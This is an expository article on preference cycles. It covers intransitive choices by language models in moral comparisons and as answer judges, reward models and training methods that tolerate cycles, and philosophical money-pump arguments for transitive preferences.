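| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
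| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The mixture test is very strict here. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only 95 per cent of the time, fails it, because 1 + 1 − 0.95 is more than 1. At least three of the eight decisive sets fail the test even though their choices are almost perfectly orderly, so the 47 failures include some that would make no practical difference. The paper doesn't report how far the failing sets missed, and it gives the tolerance for rounding only as a symbol, ε.

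The majority test also makes the preferences look more disordered than they are. The 24 sets that failed it contain 39 cyclic triples, which is 1.9 per cent of the 2,100 triples in the experiment. Fifteen of those sets have only one cyclic triple. In one of Llama 4's sets, all five cyclic triples include the same wrong, a woman refusing to stand for a judge, and the other six wrongs form a ranking.

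GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek's choices each formed a cycle, in both orders, among three scenarios: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. These cycles were GPT-5.2's only failures of the majority test. Neither random sampling nor a single ranking with unequal noise can explain them. The models may have compared different features in different pairs, but nobody has tested this.

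### When the order is reversed

The count of 26 order effects in 30 combinations of model and group does not reflect how large each effect was. Where both orders produced a ranking, GPT-5.2 changed its majority answer on at most two of the 21 pairs, and DeepSeek on at most three. Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 changed theirs on 17 to 20 pairs, so their second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first.

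Position bias alone doesn't explain this well. A model that always picked the first option would produce the same ranking in every group if the kinds of wrong kept the same positions, but Grok's rankings differ between groups. Gemini's original ranking in the fifth group is identical to GPT-5.2's, so it is odd that Gemini reverses nearly every judgment in the other order. The labels for the wrongs may have been mixed up, which is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about these three models.

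Such a mix-up would affect the count of 26 and the averages, but not the totals in the table. Reversing every answer in a set reverses the ranking, and all three tests give the same result for a ranking and its reverse.

### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues got four consistent rankings by averaging each model's sets, and these rankings also passed the mixture test. Gemini's average passed even though none of its individual sets did.

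Averaging over both option orders can hide failures of the mixture test when the two sets of choices are near-mirror images, because they cancel out. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 55 per cent of the time, fails the test. If reversing the order of the options changes these figures to 10, 10 and 45 per cent, the new choices fail too. But the averages are all 50 per cent, so they pass the test, because an even mixture of any ranking and its reverse would produce the same figures.

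GPT-5.2's average ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth group, in both orders, although the team writes that it matches no individual set. The average rankings for DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini don't match any set.

Averaging may have uncovered a weak response to severity. Human raters had judged the physical harm more severe than the disloyalty in all six groups, which fits their places at the top and bottom of the averages. But averaging can't show that a model would apply the resulting ranking to any particular choice.

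### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies appear to conflict. Each component in Chawla and colleagues' model is a mixture of rankings, because a Bradley–Terry choice is equivalent to adding random noise to every option's score and ranking the results. Mixing these components gives another mixture of rankings, so the model can only predict choices that pass the mixture test, and 47 of the 60 moral sets fail it.

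Those failures count equally against a single noisy ranking. Any Thurstone model with independent noise, whether or not the variances are equal, also produces a ranking each time it draws values for the options, so it must pass the mixture test too.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of rankings fits exactly. For the model that makes its three choices 90, 90 and 55 per cent of the time, a mixture predicts much better than a single ranking, but no mixture fits exactly. The closest mixture predicts 82, 82 and 63 per cent. The closest single ranking with equal noise predicts 78 per cent for all three, and its mean squared error is about four times as large.

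Pooling probably matters too. The tests of strong transitivity kept wording and order fixed, but the mixture was fitted to answers combined across all eight conditions. If a wording that casts the model as a professional changes its ranking, the fit may show two rankings even though the model uses only one per wording. Averaging across conditions can make answers fit a mixture but can never stop them from fitting one, so pooling favors the mixture model.

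The studies also used different material. The people in the Moral Machine dilemmas vary on a few features, such as age, sex, job and whether they are crossing legally, while the seven wrongs have little in common. The studies shared no models, and some of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering. Their models are open-weight, so for those that don't reason first, researchers could read the answer probabilities and run the exact mixture test on each wording and order separately. That would show how much of the disagreement comes from pooling them.

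Results from an earlier benchmark also favoured mixtures, and pooling may have contributed to that too. The 11 violations that Song and colleagues found among Llama models came from 60,000 choices, covering 300 combinations of model, gamble set and question format. Ten counted against a mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All came from models tuned for chat or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture was the better supported of the two accounts in most cases, and the choices of the untuned base models consistently supported it.

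However, the team combined the answers from both orders, giving 20 per pair. A base model that always said "Gamble 1" would split every pair 10–10, which would give a Bayes factor of nearly 20 in favour of a mixture but only about 1 for weak transitivity. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model with several rankings from one that ignores the gambles. The tuned models may have failed more often because they made more definite choices.

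### What each cause means for repair

Cycles caused by random error around one ranking are the easiest to fix. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer will recover the ranking, and fitted scores summarise it fairly.

If a model's answers come from several rankings, collecting more answers only makes their average more precise. That average may contain a cycle, or it may be a compromise that none of the rankings supports. Someone has to decide which ranking the model should use, by naming a point of view in the prompt or by training the model towards one. Chawla and colleagues warn that treating the average as the model's preference can blend coherent views that different users would endorse. The choice is easier for factual questions, such as Denver's population, because they have only one correct answer.

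Repeating the comparisons doesn't help if a model compares different features in different pairs, since it will produce the same cycle every time. Scoring each option separately, on one list of features with fixed weights, would guarantee a ranking. But choosing the weights is a value judgment that the developer or user has to make.

A model whose answers depend only on position or wording has no ranking to recover, and training it to answer consistently would create a preference. Unless someone has a reason to want that preference, it is more accurate to let the model answer that it has none.

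## Cycles in models that grade answers, and methods that tolerate them

Preference cycles cause practical problems when a language model works as a *model judge*, deciding which of two answers is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank AI systems, often by comparing every system with one fixed baseline. They also use the verdicts to train *reward models*, which give each answer a score, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If the verdicts contain cycles, the ranking of the systems can depend on the baseline, and no set of scores can reproduce all the verdicts.

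Some researchers also use judges to rank people. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare homeless households and, separately, patients in an emergency department. They warn that when a judge produces many cycles, a person's rank depends on how the ranking method happens to resolve those cycles.

### How often judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that normally compares each system with GPT-4-Turbo. They compared 20 systems using two judges that are now old, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each pair of answers, they averaged the judge's choice probabilities across both orders.

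In a test on four sets of three systems, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4 per cent of instructions when the systems were far apart in quality and on 8 per cent when all three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions in every set.

Most of these failures came from ties rather than cycles. The team treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie, and three answers also fail the test if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Without this allowance for ties, the failure rates fell to between 0.25 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25 and 2 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

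Counting failures treats a near miss like a flat contradiction, so the team added a measure of degree, *soft non-transitivity deviation*. It uses two of the three comparisons to predict the third. In the Bradley–Terry model log odds add up, so if s(A,B) is the log odds of A over B, then

s(A,B) should equal s(A,C) − s(B,C).

(The paper's formula has this sign reversed.) The measure converts the prediction back into a probability and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between it and the observed probability. The divergence is zero if the two match. The measure then averages the divergence over the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26.

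This measure also picks up order effects. As defined, it calculates the divergence separately for each answer order and then averages the results, so a judge that always favours the first answer scores above zero even if its averaged verdicts are all ties. That may be why GPT-3.5-Turbo scored so high while producing few real cycles.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest systems, it failed on 68 instructions, and on 67 of them at least one verdict changed with the order of the answers. It failed on only one of the 217 instructions where all three verdicts were stable. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias and the judge's own reasoning both contribute to failures, but in this set only that one failure is evidence that reasoning contributes. Position bias may not have caused all of the other 67, because judges change their verdicts most often on close pairs, where ties and cycles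 are also most likely.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers in both orders, instead of one order chosen at random, cut its failures by 17 to 44 per cent. When it had to reason first, it gave stable verdicts on more instructions (301), but its failures rose from 68 to 153.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three model judges on long answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 per cent. The paper's examples imply that it counted only cases where the first two verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If so, a judge choosing at random would violate transitivity in 50 per cent of cases, and the three rates would correspond to roughly 2, 4 and 6 per cent of all triples. The paper measured the effect of answer order separately, so some of these cycles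 may be due to the order in which the judges saw the answers.

GPT-4o had the fewest violations of the three judges but was hardly more accurate, matching the human preference 69 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the other two.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this is to be expected, because most inconsistency occurs on close pairs, where a wrong verdict barely affects the final ranking. They had six judges compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality, presenting each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. The rate of strict cycles rounded to 0.0 per cent for every judge. Almost all violations of transitivity consisted of two ties and one clear preference. *TrustJudge* (2025) also traces most violations to ties.

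A judge can violate transitivity just by missing small differences. It may be unable to separate A from B or B from C, but still rate A above C. Gemma-3-4B showed such violations in 27 per cent of triples of school texts, against about 11 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models' rankings agreed with the teachers' about equally well. A judge's stability on pairs that people rated far apart was a much better guide to its accuracy than its violation rate, although Brocai and Becker had only 12 combinations of judge and task to compare.

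### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Changing the baseline can reorder systems even when there is no majority cycle. Suppose A beats B on 55 per cent of instructions and C on 70 per cent, while B beats C on 75 per cent. The majorities fit the ranking A, B, C. If C is the baseline, however, B scores 75 per cent and A scores 70, so B comes first. If A is the baseline, B scores 45 per cent and comes second, behind A.

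Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles among their 20 systems when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. A cycle appeared when they kept only one verdict per instruction, from an order chosen at random. Even with the full data, the rankings depended heavily on which system served as the baseline. Only 20 per cent of the systems held the same place under every baseline, and two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of places on average.

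A cycle doesn't necessarily mean the judge made a mistake. One system may be best at code, another at poetry and a third at summaries. Even if the judge ranked the three perfectly on every instruction, the pairwise totals could still form a cycle.

Some baselines are also less informative than others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems as baselines with five judges and compared each ranking with one based on all pairs. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ was 0.957 when the baseline was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was the strongest system, OpenAI's o3. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other system, so those prompts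 did not help rank the others.

*Round-robin* comparison avoids choosing a baseline by comparing every system with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it raised τ with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers, from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 systems, that means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17. Correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers had helped much more, raising τ for the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking from 0.632 to 0.821.

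Comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 pairings, instead of the 19 needed to compare each with a single baseline. To reduce that number, the team compares each new system with only a few opponents of similar strength, about five on a leaderboard of 20, and the resulting ranking agrees with people almost as well.

A round robin spreads the effect of a cycle over all the scores but doesn't resolve the cycle. If there are three systems, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, all three get the same score.

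### Why one reward score cannot represent a cycle

A reward model gives each answer a single number r, so, like a utility function, it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of A over B are r(A) − r(B). Around a cycle these differences cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

If a judge makes each of the three cyclic choices 80 per cent of the time, the log odds of each choice are 1.39, and the three add up to 4.16. The reward model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, as if the judge had no preference.

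Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the number with a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their *general preference model*, each answer is an arrow from the centre of a plane to a point (x, y), and

log odds of A over B = x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B.

This equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. An answer therefore beats any answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three answers whose arrows are a third of a turn apart form a cycle in which each beats the next, and if each arrow has length 2, it does so 97 per cent of the time.

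If every answer has the same y, say 1, the formula becomes x_A − x_B, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. Exchanging A and B only changes the sign, so the order of the answers can't affect the prediction. With enough coordinates, the model can fit any pattern of log odds among a fixed set of answers. It still processes each answer only once, whereas a model that takes two answers as input must process every pair.

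On a test set built from cyclic preferences, the general preference model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. This shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain many.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The two-coordinate version cannot represent an excellent answer that beats three mediocre ones which form a cycle. The three arrows in the cycle must be spread all the way round the centre, so no fourth arrow can have all of them within the half turn ahead of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra coordinates solve this case, but that any fixed number of coordinates is too few to represent an answer that beats every member of some larger cycle.

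Their *hybrid reward-cyclic model* adds an ordinary reward to the general preference model:

log odds of A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic part.

The hybrid limits the size of its cyclic part, so a large enough reward lets the excellent answer beat the other three while they still beat each other in a circle. On artificial data with this structure, the hybrid learned faster and became more accurate than the general preference model.

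The hybrid's gains were small on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. With Google's Gemma 2B as the base, it picked the right answer 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.4 for the best general preference model and 55.9 for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 71.0 per cent, compared with 70.1 for Bradley–Terry. Removing one of the design's constraints from a larger version of the Llama hybrid raised its score by 0.6 points, so a gain of about one point is weak evidence that cycles matter on this test.

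The separation is also incomplete, because the cyclic part still favours some answers over others unless the arrows average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The size of the cyclic part therefore doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

### Choosing a mixture of answers

Representing a cycle doesn't determine what a language model should learn from it. Suppose a judge always prefers a brief answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to an example-based one, and an example-based answer to a brief one, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model that always gives the brief answer loses every comparison with a model that always gives the example-based answer. A model that picks one of the three at random wins, loses and draws equally often, whatever its opponent does.

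Game theorists call a policy a *von Neumann winner* if no opponent beats it more than half the time. If one answer beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer, so cycles among the other answers don't affect it.

When the margins in a cycle are unequal, the mixture's weights are too, and the largest weight may not go to the option with the highest average win rate. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent, a round robin puts A first, with an average win rate of 65 per cent. The von Neumann winner plays A and B one time in six each and C four times in six. A's average is high because it beats B so often, which doesn't help against an opponent that plays C.

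Judges increasingly grade answers against a checklist of several criteria. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the *Blackwell winner*, the policy with the best guaranteed result when the opponent chooses both the rival policy and the criterion.

A model then often can't guarantee a score of 50 per cent. Suppose a short answer always wins on brevity, a thorough one always wins on completeness, and identical answers draw. A model that gives each half the time scores only 25 per cent on brevity against an opponent that always gives the short answer, and no other mixture has a better worst case. If the opponent committed to its policy first, the model could copy it and score 50 per cent on both criteria. Because the order of play matters, the usual method of training a model against itself doesn't carry over.

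An unrestricted opponent can also make every policy look bad. *Back to Blackwell* therefore penalises the opponent for straying from a reference model, usually the model before training. The best reply of such an opponent has an exact formula, so there is no need to train a second model. In each round the method, called PROSPER, does the following:

- It samples answers from the current model and the reference model, and has the judge compare them on every checklist item.
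- For each prompt, it finds the item on which the current model does worst.
- It scores new answers by how often they beat the reference answers on that item, giving more weight to the reference answers that the current model tends to lose to.
- It raises the probability of the answers that score well.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. Judging checklist items one at a time produced fewer cycles than asking for one overall verdict, but didn't eliminate them. On held-out prompts, the same judge preferred the trained model to the original about three quarters of the time. The trained model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which used a different judge, rose from 42.4 to 49.2. Its average on five tests of other abilities fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

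It is less clear how much of the gain comes from handling cycles. The most relevant comparison is with a version whose opponent is always the reference model. Against a fixed opponent, each answer has a fixed win rate on each item, which amounts to a score, so cycles disappear. That version reached 47.6 on Arena-Hard, so most of the improvement didn't depend on an adaptive opponent.

### When to keep the cycles and what it costs

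Ties among close answers usually need no repair if the aim is to rank many systems, since errors on those pairs mostly cancel out. Such ties matter more when the top systems on a leaderboard are nearly equal.

Keeping cycles makes most sense when they reflect a real conflict, such as differing tastes among users or criteria that favor different answers. A single score would hide the conflict, and filtering the cyclic verdicts out of the training data would remove the evidence of it. When the cycles come from position bias or noise, fixing the judging first is better, because a von Neumann winner for a biased judge is the best policy only by that judge's verdicts.

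Scoring each answer on its own removes cycles and can also make a judge less easily swayed by style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), rewriting the losing answer to sound more assertive, flattering or wordy flipped the preference in about 35 per cent of pairwise comparisons but only 9 per cent of comparisons based on separate scores. However, separate scores distinguish less finely between answers, and *TrustJudge* reports that they can contradict the same judge's pairwise verdicts.

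Methods that tolerate cycles give up a single score for how good an answer is, so there is no simple way to check whether training has made a model better. A mixture also makes the model less predictable, since two users who ask the same question may get different kinds of answer. Setting the temperature to zero removes the mixture's guarantee, because the model no longer mixes its answers.

Using a mixture may be harmless for an essay question, but in an emergency department it means that chance decides which patient a doctor sees first. Having few cycles wouldn't guarantee a stable order of patients either. In the tests by Pokharel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B produced the fewest cycles on all four sets of cases, but Qwen2.5 7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

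## The money-pump argument for transitive preferences

A judge whose verdicts form a cycle can still be useful if nobody needs a single ranking from it. But supporters of the money-pump argument think a preference cycle is a fault in any agent, because a trader could use the cycle to take the agent's money and give nothing in return.

### Three swaps

Suppose an agent prefers a lamp to a rug, the rug to a chair, and the chair to the lamp. It would pay $1 to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with the lamp and $10, and a trader offers three swaps at $1 each.

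| Swap | Agent then has |
|---|---|
| Lamp for chair | Chair and $9 |
| Chair for rug | Rug and $8 |
| Rug for lamp | Lamp and $7 |

Every swap gives the agent something it prefers, but it ends up with the lamp it started with and $3 less. The trader can then repeat the swaps.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it with a professor who has three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate at $5,500 and assistant at $6,000. The professor takes the more prestigious post when the salaries are close and the better-paid one when they are far apart. They therefore prefer full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full, and a dean collects $20 for each change of contract in this cycle. Gustafsson suspects that the 1955 paper was making the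 milder point that the professor would regret choosing any of the three contracts, because they would always prefer another.

Later writers set out what the argument needs. In Gustafsson's version, the main premises are roughly these:

- If the agent prefers one option to another, it would pay at least a tiny amount to get it.
- Its preferences stay the same during the trades.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open.
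- The series of offers is possible, and the agent knows from the start what the offers will be.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force an otherwise rational agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The agent has to know about the offers because losing money to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show irrationality. Given the last premise, it doesn't matter whether such a trader will ever turn up.

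The three swaps also rely on an assumption that isn't on this list. The agent treats each offer as if it were the last.

### An agent that looks ahead

An agent that knows about all three swaps can work backwards from the final one, a method called *backward induction*. At the third swap, it would trade the rug for the lamp. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with the lamp and $7, while refusing would leave it with the chair and $9. The agent prefers the chair, so it would refuse. Accepting the first swap therefore leads to the chair and $9, while refusing leads to the lamp and $10. The agent accepts the first swap and refuses the second.

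The agent accepts the first swap because it can stop afterward. It pays $1 for a chair that it prefers to the lamp, and nobody has exploited it. If it had to accept all three swaps or none, it would refuse.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) responded with a more persistent trader, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. There are three rounds. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) simplified the scheme so that only the swap from rug to lamp costs $1. The table shows what the agent will end up with, given what it holds and how many rounds remain. A dash marks a case that can't arise.

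| Rounds left | Holding the lamp | Holding the rug | Holding the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chair | Lamp, less $1 | Rug |
| 2 | Rug | – | Lamp, less $1 |
| 3 | Lamp, less $1 | – | – |

With one round left, the agent accepts any swap the trader offers. With two rounds left, if it holds the chair, accepting eventually leaves it with the lamp less $1 and refusing leaves it with the rug, so it accepts. If it holds the lamp instead, accepting eventually leaves it with the rug and refusing leaves it with the chair, so it also accepts. In the first round, accepting eventually leaves it with the lamp less $1 and refusing leaves it with the rug, so it accepts. The agent therefore makes all three swaps and pays $1 to get its own lamp back, even though it foresaw the whole sequence.

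The weakness of this calculation is that it includes what the agent would do after making a mistake. If refusing the first offer is irrational, an agent that has refused it has reason to doubt its judgment, and perhaps shouldn't count on choosing well in the next two rounds.

### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed another pump to avoid this problem. The agent starts with the lamp, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent can keep the lamp for free by refusing all three.

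| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Swap the lamp for the chair | Chair | Lamp | Accept |
| 2. Swap the lamp for the rug | Rug | Chair, through offer 3 | Accept |
| 1. Pay $1 to end the trading | Lamp, less $1 | Rug, through offer 2 | Accept |

The table shows the backward induction from top to bottom. The agent pays $1 immediately because it expects that it would otherwise end up with the rug.

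This pump doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first two offers. It would still be rational at the third and would take the chair. But it prefers the rug to the chair, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. An agent that had rationally refused the first offer would therefore take the rug at the second. But it prefers the lamp less $1 to the rug, so refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

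The same method works for a cycle of any length. If each preference also holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, a long enough series of offers can make the agent pay a million dollars at the start.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule that would block this. The agent should avoid, where it can, any move that might lead to a result it wouldn't pick if it could choose among all the results at once. It wouldn't pick the lamp less $1, because the lamp without the $1 loss is better and also beats everything that the lamp less $1 beats, so it refuses to pay.

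Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses a lottery. The agent has a ticket with an equal chance of winning the lamp, the rug or the chair. After the draw, the trader will offer, for $2, to swap the prize for the one the agent prefers to it. Assuming its preferences are strong enough to outweigh $2, the agent will make the swap whichever prize it wins. Keeping the ticket therefore means an equal chance of ending up with each prize, less $2. Before the draw, the trader offers to go away for $1.

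It makes sense for the agent to pay for protection from its own later choices, since the chances are the same and the loss is smaller. Ahmed's rule doesn't help, because both available results are worse than having the ticket and making no payments.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent could decide at the start to refuse every offer and keep the lamp. In the pump with the upfront payment, this works only if the agent turns down the chair at the third offer, even though it prefers the chair to the lamp. Edward McClennen and other philosophers have defended this kind of *resolute choice*.

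Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to follow a plan one no longer prefers to follow, because the plan has stopped serving one's ends. The agent might instead change its preferences so that it no longer wants the chair, but then it has given up its cyclic preferences, and the argument has succeeded. It might also make itself unable to abandon the plan. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option that wasn't in the original problem.

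His objection to resolute choice depends on the premise that only the options still open matter, which a defender of plans rejects. A developer could build a system that sticks to its plans, but an agent with cyclic preferences still has to choose a plan. The possible results are the lamp, the lamp less $1, the rug and the chair, and the agent prefers one of the others to each of them. Sticking to a plan can therefore save the agent's money only if something besides its cyclic preferences guides its choice of plan.

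### Describing the options more finely

Some apparent cycles disappear when the outcomes are described more precisely. The philosopher John Broome imagines someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because they think it would be cowardly to stay at home when they could have gone climbing. "Home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are then different outcomes, so the preferences contain no cycle. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a simpler case. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back ends up where they started, with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

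Without a limit, this defence would excuse any series of choices. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. One can always suppose that the agent wanted a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

Gustafsson sets the limit by treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. He also argues that it's irrational to care about being money-pumped for its own sake, since a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may care about, which a purely formal theory of choice wouldn't do. Someone who hates being made a fool of may reasonably be unconvinced.

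Still, anyone who defends a cycle this way has to name a difference that matters. Cowardice is a plausible one, but it is much harder to defend a model's cycle by claiming that an option is worth more when the prompt lists it first.

### Does losing money show irrationality?

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave this question open in their joint paper. In his book, Gustafsson argues that it does. He holds that a possible loss is enough, regardless of how often people meet such traders or how much they lose, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to encounter.

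Critics have objected that money-pump arguments would also rule out good preferences. Suppose a trader makes someone an endless series of offers, each for more money than the last, but anyone who accepts every offer has to give all the money back and pay a fee. A person who prefers more money to less would seem to accept each offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require accepting every offer, because a person who expected to accept all the later offers should refuse the first.

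Veit thinks that whether rationality requires transitivity depends on what a model of choice is for, and he rejects the idea that one true theory of rationality settles the question. On that view, a money pump is a reason to want transitive preferences in an agent that trades, but it may matter little for one that writes poems.

Even if the argument against strict cycles doesn't settle whether they are irrational, it shows that an agent with a stable cycle can be made to pay for nothing, with full knowledge of the offers, if it looks ahead and always follows its preferences among the options still open. The agent can avoid this by dropping a preference, acting against one, or finding a difference between the options that removes the cycle, but in each case it stops using the original cycle to guide its actions.

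### Cycles that include indifference

Transitivity also rules out some patterns that aren't strict cycles. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. The upfront pump doesn't force this person to pay, because it requires a strict preference at every step.

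Gustafsson closes the gap with lotteries. Here is a version with a die and three tickets.

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| 3 or 4 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| 5 or 6 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

For this drinker, ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 if the roll is 1 or 2, and equally good otherwise. Ticket 2 compares with ticket 3 in the same way, and ticket 3 with ticket 1. If a ticket is preferable when it is never worse and sometimes better, the drinker has a strict preference cycle over the tickets, and the upfront pump works again.

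The drinker could reject that principle, since all three tickets give the same chance of each cup. The case against cycles that include indifference is therefore somewhat weaker than the case against strict cycles. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity as a whole also assumes completeness, while his argument against strict cycles doesn't.

### A pump for preferential gaps

Consider again the person torn between teaching and translating, for whom an extra $100 doesn't settle the matter. They have an offer to teach with the extra $100. They can swap it for the translating job, then swap that for the teaching job without the $100. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but if they make both, they have lost $100 for nothing.

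However, they can refuse either swap, by keeping the first offer or by stopping at translating. Gustafsson also argues that a careful person would refuse the first swap, because it might lead to something worse than what they have and can't lead to anything they prefer.

He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The person now has the ordinary teaching job, and the gap is wide enough that a few dollars make no difference. There are four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

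1. Pay $1 to keep the teaching job.
2. Pay $2 to keep the teaching job.
3. Swap it for the translating job.
4. Swap it for the translating job and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the person might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving them with translating less $1, with no chance of anything they prefer to translating for free, so they would accept the third offer. At the second offer, they choose between teaching less $2 and translating, and they might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving them with teaching less $2, with no chance of anything they prefer to teaching less $1. The cautious choice is to accept the first offer and pay the $1, although they could have kept the teaching job for nothing.

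### Never settling for less than one has refused

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues endorse this reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

In the two-swap pump, the person who has given up teaching with the extra $100 will not accept teaching without it. In the pump with four offers, someone who has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2, and someone who has refused to translate without paying will not pay to translate. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to translating or to teaching without paying. Neither is worse than paying $1 to teach, and teaching without paying is better, so the person has no reason to pay.

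The policy never makes such an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This is a problem only if the agent prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned down X when both alternatives were worse.

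The proof fails for a strict cycle. In the upfront pump, suppose the agent with the lamp refuses to pay $1 and then refuses the rug. The policy now forbids it from taking the chair, which it considers worse than the rug, so it must keep the lamp even though it prefers the chair. The policy still prevents the loss, but only by overriding a preference. When an agent has gaps in its preferences, the policy just decides between options that those preferences leave open.

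Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into a formal rule. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that isn't worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a result worse than another it could have secured, and extends the proof to plans with uncertain outcomes. The proofs allow gaps in the agent's preferences and even some failures of transitivity, but they exclude any cycle that contains a strict preference.

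Gustafsson already replies to policies of this kind in his book. Someone who reaches the fourth offer can no longer translate for free, but if they prefer neither of the two remaining options, he sees nothing irrational about paying $1 to do so. They may have been wrong to refuse the third offer, but that is in the past. The disagreement is again about the premise that only the options still open matter.

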